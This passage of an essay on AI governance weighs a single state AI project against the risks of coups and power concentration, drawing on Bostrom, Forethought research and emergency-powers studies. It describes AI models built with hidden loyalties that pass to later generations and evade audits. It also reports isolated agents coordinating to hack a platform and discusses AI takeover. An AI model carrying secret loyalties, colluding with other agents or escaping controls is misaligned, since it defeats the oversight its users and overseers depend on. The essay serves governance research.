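A critic might answer that closeness is the wrong test for AI. People can watch an army approach, but a self-improving system might become uncontrollable within weeks, and they might recognise the danger only after losing the power to stop it. This objection is serious, and it is a good reason to act early with measures that break no fundamental rule, such as inspections, licences and better security, which a legislature can approve in the normal way. But bombing a foreign data centre would kill people and could start a war, so a government would still have to show that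 nothing milder would work, as Britain could in 1940 when it had only its bombers.

Another problem with relaxing the test is that the emergency may never end if a danger counts as close whenever it might arrive without warning. Walzer wrote that supreme emergency had become a permanent condition under nuclear deterrence, in which governments threaten for decades to kill millions of civilians.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

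In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that some dangers may leave no time to prepare once they are close. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, like nuclear weapons. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anybody could have made an atomic bomb from a battery, a metal object and some glass. Somebody would eventually have used one, and no government could have confiscated all the glass in time.

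Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

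Devastation, for Bostrom, means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This would be a global catastrophe, though not necessarily an existential one, so his argument doesn't rely on the value of the far future. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration |
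|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Atomic bombs made from everyday materials |
| 2a | Powerful states have a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Many people each gain by doing a little damage | A climate far more sensitive to emissions than ours |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

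AI could create more than one of these types of vulnerability. A model that helped any user design a deadly virus would be a type 1 vulnerability, and Bostrom himself lists AI among the technologies that might create a type 2a vulnerability.

One of Bostrom's historical cases closely resembles a race for superintelligence. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Bostrom thinks that if they had instead found a 1 per cent chance, and needed ten more years of study to settle the matter, the project's leaders might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would not wait. Such calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15.

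Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. He thinks stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would achieve little against type 1 vulnerabilities, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. Suppose a new weapon will devastate civilisation if enough people are willing to use it, and the number required is between one and 100,000, with each of the five tenfold steps equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would lower the chance of devastation by only about six percentage points, because halving covers about three-tenths of a tenfold step (the logarithm of 2 is about 0.3) and each step has a 20% probability.

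The remaining options are much stronger policing and global governance. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene if someone seems to be preparing an act of mass destruction. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Global governance would similarly restrain states. For the purposes of his argument, it could come from an international institution or from one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency.

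Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a threat to appear before building a surveillance system, because a dangerous discovery might leave them only hours or days. They could instead build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He concedes that even an idle system could make oppression more likely.

The vulnerable world hypothesis offers some support to advocates of a state AI programme. It is a reason to want an authority that can stop the most dangerous projects, and a dominant superpower would be one such authority. But it is not a reason for that authority to build the technology. A national race to superintelligence would itself be a type 2a vulnerability until somebody won it, because it would give powerful actors incentives to act in ways that could devastate civilisation.

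### Bostrom's critics

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that responses to catastrophic risk can be dangerous too. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a crisis to strengthen their authority and hide how they exercise it. The greater the fear, the more power people will hand over, so the fear of extinction could justify almost anything. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which larger emergency powers were associated with more deaths, even after the researchers accounted for the severity of each disaster.

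They see little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the organisations most likely to run it, such as armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states, often create the dangers themselves. In AI, for example, the same few companies could build both the most powerful models and the software used to watch everyone else.

Bostrom raises many of these concerns himself. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress permanently. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Cremer and Kemp are not reassured, because his paper also contains a box of policy implications that an aspiring autocrat could quote without the caveats. One of these implications is that general protection against some inventions would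 require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

The two sides also disagree about whether people can stop developing a dangerous technology. Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly, partly because he counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe. They point to a 1970s treaty that banned the military use of weather modification and seems to have curtailed research on it. But armies had not found weather modification very useful, so they lost little by giving it up. A ban on superintelligence would require governments to give up something they expect to be immensely valuable, and somebody would have to enforce it. As long as training requires huge data centres, inspectors could enforce it without watching ordinary citizens. Bostrom suggests something similar for biology, where a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone else.

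Cremer and Kemp favour a democratic remedy in which citizens' assemblies would examine proposals for reducing extreme risks. They argue that diverse groups make better decisions and that the public is often more cautious than its government. An assembly couldn't respond to a threat that develops in hours, or easily judge secret intelligence, but it could decide in advance which powers a government may use.

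In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković offers two additions to Bostrom's proposals. The first is to map which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies and then avoid developing those technologies. Researchers could make such a map because inventions depend on earlier ones. A good map would help governments, but it would also help malicious people find dangerous technologies. Bostrom describes the same dilemma for a physicist who has discovered an easy way to make a bomb and can't explain why others should stop their research without revealing the secret.

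Ćirković's second point is that oppression may create the people surveillance is meant to catch. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, though a novel is weak evidence for it. If Bostrom's arithmetic is right, the effect on the danger may be modest. Doubling the number of would-be destroyers would raise the chance of devastation by about six percentage points, and halving the number would lower it by the same amount.

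### What became of the bomb's justification

The atomic bomb project is the best-documented case of a programme that continued after the emergency that prompted it had passed. Its scientists had feared a German bomb, and the American government sent a mission, code-named Alsos, to find out whether one existed. The mission followed the Allied armies through Europe, looking for German physicists and their papers. In November 1944 it captured documents in Strasbourg that led its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, to conclude that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. By the end of April 1945 the mission had found the unfinished German reactor, which left little doubt that he was right.

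Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos only because he feared a German bomb. He left after learning late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb programme. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues had stayed out of curiosity to see whether the bomb would work, while others had hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

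The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. By then officials had a new reason for the bomb, to end the war with Japan quickly, and people still argue about whether it was a good one. It differed from the reason that had persuaded the scientists to start, but few of them reconsidered. Bostrom notes that Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the letter to Roosevelt, unsuccessfully urged the government to demonstrate the weapon over an unpopulated area first.

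Control and secrecy also continued after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly on the material for bombs and the plants that made it. Information about atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it until the government chose to release it. Even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, lost access to it. Yet the act also corrected some wartime arrangements. Congress passed it openly and moved the programme from the army to a civilian commission. In 1954 Congress let companies own nuclear reactors. Democratic governments can therefore loosen emergency controls, although the secrecy rules for weapons remain in force.

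The president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the generals. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour, the rule also allowed a faster response, since a president who had to consult Congress might not be able to retaliate in time. Even today, no other official has to agree to a launch.

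Cremer and Kemp call this arrangement profoundly autocratic. They recall President Nixon's boast that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. They also doubt that secrecy did much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, though it weakened democratic control over the armed forces. Bostrom's account of the Soviet programme supports their doubt about secrecy. According to him, Soviet scientists would have built a bomb at most a year or two later without their spies, so perfect secrecy would have gained the United States little time.

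### Emergency powers and democratic decline

The bomb is only one case, but Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if a democracy normally had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 per cent.

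An earlier version of the study covered the same number of countries and the same years but put the increase at 59 per cent, so the result depends partly on the method. Lührmann and Rooney described that version in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They used the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 episodes of substantial decline, and accounted for economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy eventually collapsed in 86 per cent of cases.

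It is hard to tell how much of the democratic decline the emergencies caused. A leader who already intends to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency. Turmoil can also cause both emergencies and democratic decline, and *State of Emergency* (2024) finds that major government crises, riots and revolutions are most likely to trigger a declaration. In Turkey, President Erdogan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, then jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed over 140,000 from their jobs. He had pressured judges and journalists for years before the coup attempt. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) themselves suggested that emergencies may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make the illness worse.

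Natural disasters help to show whether declaring an emergency itself weakens democracy, because politicians don't cause them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz examined established democracies between 1973 and 2018. He found no link between democratic decline and emergencies declared after natural disasters, but he did find one for emergencies declared over domestic events that people had caused. The legal declaration alone may therefore do little harm, and much may depend on the leader and the kind of crisis. An AI emergency would belong to the second, more worrying group, because people would have caused it, experts would disagree about how serious it was, and the government could blame particular companies or countries.

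Established democracies can also abuse emergency powers. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, about one in seven, and found autocracies more likely to break their constitutions. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that better rule of law was associated with a higher risk. Governments with no plan to end democracy may still exceed their powers when a danger is frightening and new, as a danger from AI would be.

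None of these studies concerned a technology programme, and a government could take control of AI without declaring a formal emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, considers three ways terrorism might damage democracy. It tentatively finds emergency powers less important than the growth of a repressive state apparatus and a populist style of politics. The growth of the state apparatus is more relevant to AI than populism is, because a secret national project would create agencies, buildings and careers that could outlast any emergency declaration.

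### What an emergency claim should answer

According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, about 90 per cent of constitutions have rules for emergencies, specifying such things as who can declare one, when they can do so and what powers follow. Anyone who wants exceptional control over AI should likewise be able to say who would declare the emergency, who would check the evidence for it and what would end it.

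The people who declare an emergency should not be the ones who gain power from it. An AI emergency would give a president more authority and security agencies bigger budgets, and it might give a favoured lab a monopoly. This is a reason to have the legislature decide, and to require it to specify whether the danger is to one country or to humanity. But a formal requirement may not be enough unless somebody can enforce it. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because some leaders expected a refusal and went ahead without asking. Peltz found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours, and the constitutional court later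 removed him from office.

Reviewers who don't depend on the programme need to assess the evidence. The Alsos mission did its work well, but it answered to General Groves, who ran the project whose purpose it was testing. An AI programme justified by secret reports about China, or by a lab's private tests of its own model, would have the same weakness. The reviewers would need access to the secret material and the freedom to say publicly that the material doesn't support the claim.

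Emergencies are also easier to declare than to end. An American president can renew a national emergency every year, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. In 2019 both chambers of Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. A safer rule would let emergency powers lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature voted to renew them.

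The programme's founders could also name in advance the finding that would end it. A programme founded to beat a Chinese crash programme, for example, should lose its exceptional powers if reviewers found that the Chinese programme did not exist. Nobody had made such a rule for the bomb, so no one was obliged to stop after the Alsos findings. A rule like this is harder to write for loss of control over AI, because no enemy will surrender and researchers may never be able to prove that the danger has passed. Fixed expiry dates matter most for such a threat, because no event would otherwise end the powers.

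## Concentrated control as a catastrophic risk of its own

A law that ends a leader's emergency powers on a fixed date works only if soldiers and officials stop obeying the leader after that date. Rulers have always depended on such people. Even an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, needs officers to carry out the order. If AI systems could replace those officers and the rest of the army and civil service, a leader might keep power regardless of the law. A state project that puts the most capable AI under one authority could therefore lead to the kind of permanent dictatorship its founders feared from a rival. Premise 5, that the programme adds less danger than it removes, depends on how likely such a dictatorship is and how bad it would be.

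### Why rulers need other people

In episode 46 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought describes Naunihal Singh's theory of how military coups succeed. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own comrades, so they support whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the army is behind them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army can be enough, even if most of the others would prefer the old government. But the new rulers still need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

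Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to be. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that democracies now erode more often because elected leaders remove the limits on their own power than because of coups. These leaders need help too, and they must give their supporters some justification for each step.

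Many soldiers and officials have carried out terrible orders, so the need for their cooperation has often failed to prevent atrocities. Still, every earlier weapon has needed people to use it, and they could refuse. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own products to seize power. He suggests this is because the soldiers who operate the weapons are committed to the rule of law, and because an army buys from several companies, which would have to conspire with each other. But a fully autonomous weapon needs no crew, and a single company's AI might design and run most of an army's weapons.

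### Three mechanisms

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI to replace the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this could become possible once AI surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. They describe three ways it could happen.

The simplest route to concentrated control is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders. In one hypothetical scenario, tension with a rival power makes the army rush to buy robots, and developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first. Davidson believes the American constitution's design clearly limits the president's control over the army, but he isn't confident that its text rules out a robot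 army loyal to the president alone.

It is hard to write a rule for when military robots should refuse orders. A robot that judges for itself whether an order is legal has to decide what to do when the president and the courts disagree, and generals may not trust it to make that decision. AI that is loyal to a leader could also weaken a democracy without any robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for every minor offence, without relying on officials who might leak the plan or refuse to take part.

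The next mechanism is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users but secretly serves one person. The leaders of AI projects are best placed to arrange this. Once AI had replaced a project's researchers, the project's head could order the AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until the army was using some of the models.

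AI is already taking over more of this research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes early experiments with the first test models that have limited hidden loyalties. These loyalties can escape audits that don't examine a model's internal workings.

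A hidden loyalty is risky for the plotter, however. Davidson told AXRP that somebody might test a stored copy of the model five years later and expose the plot. Armies will also probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and it may be very hard to make enough of them secretly loyal.

The last mechanism is exclusive access to AI that is far more capable than anyone else's. A project may keep its most dangerous capabilities from the public and most of its own staff, while its chief executive or a few senior officials demand access. They could use the AI to hack into the army's robots, develop weapons in secret, or get much better political advice than their opponents. Chan and colleagues warn that the checks within and between governments and companies work only while nobody can vastly out-think the others. One of them, Samuel Hammond, proposed the Manhattan Project for AI safety in 2023.

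These mechanisms reinforce each other. Davidson doubts that exclusive access to AI would be enough for a coup unless the AI became extraordinarily powerful. He thinks a leader with exclusive access would most likely ask the AI how to get loyal systems installed throughout the government and the army.

### What a single state project would change

A single project would most clearly strengthen exclusive access, because without competitors it would have little commercial reason to share its best models. It would also make hidden loyalties harder to find. If two labs build their models independently, each can examine the other's, and the army can let one lab's AI control a robot while the other lab's AI can shut the robot down. A single project would have to check its models with its own AI, which might have the same hidden loyalty. The army would depend entirely on that project, so one hidden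 loyalty or security flaw could affect all its robots.

The effect on openly loyal AI is probably smaller, because a president can demand obedient systems from several companies too. A company that refuses may suffer for it, as Anthropic did in 2026, but it can take the government to court. The head of a state project who objected would be easier to replace, and secrecy rules might keep the dispute from the public.

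A state project could also make some kinds of coup less likely. Better security would make it harder for a foreign spy or a rogue engineer to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. Government officials inside the project could watch its executives. If the project ended a race between companies, auditors might have more time to examine each model before anyone used it. Davidson believes a very carefully designed project could make a coup less likely than it is now, because the labs now face so few constraints. He thinks several regulated projects would be safer still, which is consistent with his and Hadshar's earlier conclusion about a single Western project.

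Whether a coup would threaten humanity or only one country depends on how far ahead that country is in AI. If its AI is no better than other countries', its new dictator can't dominate them. Davidson thinks a democratic United States would be unlikely to take complete control of the world even with a large lead, because many groups would share power and some of them value trade and allies. A dictator could ignore those groups. An American project that built superintelligence first would therefore make any later coup there far more dangerous, even if it didn't make one more likely.

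### Slower routes to the same result

Power can become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* considers how a small number of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. No government has that much power today, so seizing a government would be only a step towards it. She thinks economic forces and interference with people's understanding of events could also contribute.

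Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue become less accountable to their people. Public ownership would prevent a few private shareholders from becoming enormously rich, but it would not solve this problem, because a government that owned the only AI project would depend even less on its citizens' taxes.

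A company or country could also outgrow everyone else. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. After 30 years it would have about 97 per cent. Hadshar sees many complications that make this less likely, and she calls all the economic routes speculative.

People might fail to resist because they don't understand what is happening. AI companies and governments can keep their work secret, and AI may advance too quickly for people to follow. Many people may come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that made them. Hadshar considers this the least studied danger. She doubts that it could concentrate power to an extreme degree without the other dangers, but it could make a coup or a monopoly harder to stop.

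In one of her invented scenarios, the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and lab executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035 those advisers are steering every major decision the way the company's executives want, and the executives no longer need a coup. The scenario illustrates why formal government control might not put elected officials in charge, since officials who can't evaluate the technology themselves depend on the people who can.

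*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) fairly objects that concentration alone is not a catastrophe. The argument also has to explain how concentration becomes harmful and why people can't correct it. Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings lose their force once AI does the work and the fighting, and that AI could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. This is persuasive for a world that has already automated nearly everything. Before then, if control concentrates gradually, voters and legislatures have more time than they would in a coup, and could use it to tax AI profits or break up a monopoly.

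### The case for trusting a government more

Someone who supports a single project can accept all of this and reply that private control is worse. Citizens can vote a president out, courts can overrule him, and Congress can investigate him and refuse him money. They have much less power over the head of a company. Even shareholders may have little, as at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Davidson himself sees few effective checks on the heads of AI companies and thinks they will probably use AI to increase their own influence. He cites the example of Elon Musk, who he says changed the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it would promote political views Musk likes.

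A chief executive may also gain exclusive access more easily than a president, who would first have to intervene in the company's work. The company has its newest models before anyone else does, and when Forethought published its study, American law did not require the company to disclose what those models could do. Chan and colleagues find that reporting rules still don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research.

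Keeping several labs doesn't spread power very widely either. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Three labs with three powerful chief executives are better than one, but hundreds of millions of people still have no say in what they do. The labs also stop being a check on each other if one pulls far ahead, or if the army buys from only one. Restraining the companies through regulation requires giving officials more power, which Hadshar acknowledges could make a government coup easier.

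Hadshar lists three ways that concentrating power could reduce other dangers. A sole developer would have no competitors and so less reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, there would be no more wars between great powers. If only one organisation had AI that could help design biological weapons, fewer people could misuse it. But she argues that the struggle to become the sole power might itself be very dangerous, and that regulation and international agreements could reduce the same risks.

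The comparison with chief executives is right about the present, but an elected government is accountable because it depends on officials, soldiers and voters, whom AI could make unnecessary. A government also has an army, a police force and the legal authority to use them, while a company would have to deceive or defeat the state to seize power. Davidson points out that a president can install loyal AI openly and call it legitimate, whereas a chief executive has to hide it. Companies have helped arrange coups in poor countries, including the original "banana republics", but this is rare, and the companies usually came from much richer countries.

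The state's military advantage over companies matters less as AI becomes more capable. If a company's AI could defeat the army, the government could no longer protect people from the company's chief executive. People who expect superintelligence to be that powerful are right to want public control over private labs, but they have just as much reason to fear a president who controls both the superintelligence and the army. Companies and the government can each resist the other as long as they remain separate, and a state project would end that separation.

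### Comparing the two risks

Whether a project makes the world safer depends on how much it changes each risk. As an example with invented figures, suppose that without a project there is a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of AI and a 2 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship. Suppose also that a single state project would cut the first risk to 6 per cent but raise the second to 5 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, the total risk falls from 12 to 11 per cent, so premise 5 holds. If the project instead raises the risk of dictatorship to 8 per cent, the total rises to 14 per cent and premise 5 fails.

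Not everyone will consider the outcomes equally bad. Assume for now that losing control means extinction, and that a permanent dictatorship is *d* times as bad as extinction. The expected loss is 10 + 2*d* without the project, and either 6 + 5*d* or 6 + 8*d* with it. The table gives the results as percentages of the loss from extinction.

| How bad dictatorship is | No project | Project, 5% risk of dictatorship | Project, 8% risk of dictatorship |
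|---|---|---|---|
| Not bad at all (*d* = 0) | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Half as bad as extinction (*d* = 0.5) | 11 | 8.5 | 10 |
| As bad as extinction (*d* = 1) | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Twice as bad as extinction (*d* = 2) | 14 | 16 | 22 |

The project is worthwhile if *d* is below about 1.33 at a 5 per cent risk of dictatorship, or below about 0.67 at an 8 per cent risk. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about the project if they assign different values to *d*.

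The economists' method, which counts only deaths, would set *d* at 0 if the dictator killed nobody. Someone who thinks life under a permanent dictatorship would be worth 5 per cent as much as a good future would set it at 0.95. Hadshar mentions some reasons for a lower figure, though she doesn't find them very convincing. AI might make everyone rich, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to torture dissidents. But a cruel ruler could keep people alive in misery, which might be worse than extinction.

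It is also uncertain whether losing control of AI would mean extinction. If AI took over and people survived, their future would depend on the AI's goals. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, leans towards the view in its title because developers train AI to be helpful and honest, while the people most willing to seize power tend to be selfish and may be vengeful or sadistic. The note also gives reasons for the opposite view. If an AI seizes power, its training has at least partly failed, and future models will learn more from completing tasks and less from lessons in good behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalled that several people on that site had concluded that a human takeover would probably be better.

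How this dispute is resolved can change whether the project is justified. If losing control is only half as bad as extinction and *d* is 0.95, the expected loss is 6.9 without the project and 7.75 with it, even when the risk of dictatorship rises only to 5 per cent. The loss is higher because the project would replace a danger that is less terrible than people had assumed with a worse one.

The two outcomes may not be entirely separate either. A leader who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with each other and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Incidents like this might discourage someone planning a coup, but Davidson warns that a president might stage one with AI that only seemed loyal and then lose power to it. In that case, a project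 that made a coup easier would also make it easier for AI to escape human control, and the 6 per cent in the example would be too low.

### How good the evidence is

There is no reliable estimate of the risk of an AI-enabled coup. Davidson told AXRP that he put the risk in the United States at 10 per cent, but called the figure "very made up" and said he would give a similar one for an AI takeover. He explained it by imagining two necessary steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which would give 16 per cent. He wondered whether the figure should be higher still, because either a company or a president could attempt a coup. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reports his estimate as 10 per cent over the next 30 years. These figures are for coups, and some of the resulting dictatorships might not last.

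A larger group of experts gave a higher figure for a much broader danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, those who rated "power centralization" gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11 per cent if governments and companies took practical precautions.

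The survey shows that many experts take the danger seriously, but its figures don't measure the risk of a permanent dictatorship, because the category also covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, reflects uncertainty about the experts' average and doesn't measure how likely they are to be right. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated against real events. They also report that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths.

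There is no better number in the historical record. The coups since 1950 mostly took place outside mature democracies, and all of them needed human soldiers. They are good evidence that people will seize power when they can, but they can't show how often someone with an AI army would succeed.

Premise 5 depends on how much a state project would change the risk, which none of these sources estimates. There are good reasons to expect a single project to raise the risk of dictatorship, especially by concentrating access and removing independent auditors, but nobody knows by how much. The benefit is just as uncertain. If the project in the example cut the risk of losing control only to 8 per cent, the total risk would rise from 12 to 13 per cent instead of falling to 11. A difference of two percentage points therefore determines whether the project raises or lowers the total risk, and experts'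 estimates of existential risk from AI differ by far more than that.

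## Ways to run a large programme without a single controller

People who accept that a state project could end in dictatorship may still support one if every alternative looks worse. Premise 4 is that no arrangement that spreads control more widely would do nearly as well. Researchers have designed several such arrangements for AI, and diplomats tried to set one up for atomic energy 80 years ago.

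### The plans of 1946

During the Second World War the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control. Early in 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, drew up a plan for this. Its advisers, led by David Lilienthal, included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that under the plan countries would have surrendered the technology to an international body. That body would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Governments could still have done safer work, such as medical research.

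The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that only an international authority be allowed to run plants that make nuclear fuel, rather than relying on inspection alone, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make fuel for bombs. Inspectors would not have had to work out what a national plant was for, since its existence would already have broken the rules. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries. If a government had seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would have been alerted and would have had plants on theirs.

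In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations. It added certain punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission supported the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

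Stalin was already building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in a closed country, so he might have rejected any plan. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw this plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. They argue that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

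The plan would have put all the dangerous work under one authority without putting it under one government. Some of the designs for AI make the same distinction.

### Six designs for AI

| Design | Who decides | Who can veto | Who gets access | How it ends | Main danger left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project with safeguards | Project leaders and the president | An expert board, on safety | The government | No fixed date | Concentrated power at home |
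| One project for the largest training runs | The project on training, companies on uses | Outside overseers | Many companies and their customers | No fixed date | The project ignores its limits |
| Open global investment | Company boards and shareholders | The host government, and perhaps groups of foreign states | Customers, if the host government allows it | New rules replace it once superintelligence arrives | The host government takes over |
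| International project | The United States, on most matters | The United States, or four of nine founders on major decisions | Members, and other countries that follow the rules | Members renegotiate it by 2045 at the latest | A race with countries that stay out |
| Safety laboratory | Member states | Nobody, over what companies build | Everyone, through published research | No fixed date | Companies build unsafe systems anyway |
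| Treaty halt | The United States and China | Either of them | Everyone, to existing models | Governments agree that it is safe to continue | Secret projects |

The national project centralises control by putting development under one authority and one government, but is designed to make that control safer. The other designs spread at least some of the control.

### A national project with safeguards

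Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to reduce the danger if the US government centralises AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would give the legal power to stop the project.

The board would vote before the main training run, after it, before staff could use the model in their own work, and before the model got access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. American nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

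Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. A designated colleague would carry out the halt and would have no contact with the model, in case it could talk them out of it. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.

Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could apply the same limits to all its work without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. But she acknowledges that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If the board applied her standard strictly, the project would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. She therefore wants its leaders to remain willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly, which would be difficult for a project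 that Congress had funded to beat China.

The board would also have little power to prevent a dictatorship, because Hastings-Woodhouse limits it to technical safety, and a model that reliably obeyed only the president could pass every technical check. She does want plans for responding to a power grab inside the project, but her study mostly leaves out concentrated power.

### Centralising only the largest training runs

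Restricting what a central project may do is one way to limit its power. Forethought's research note on a single Western project suggests that the project could carry out only safety testing and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would then have to give several private companies models almost as good as its best. The companies would adapt these models to particular uses and sell access to them.

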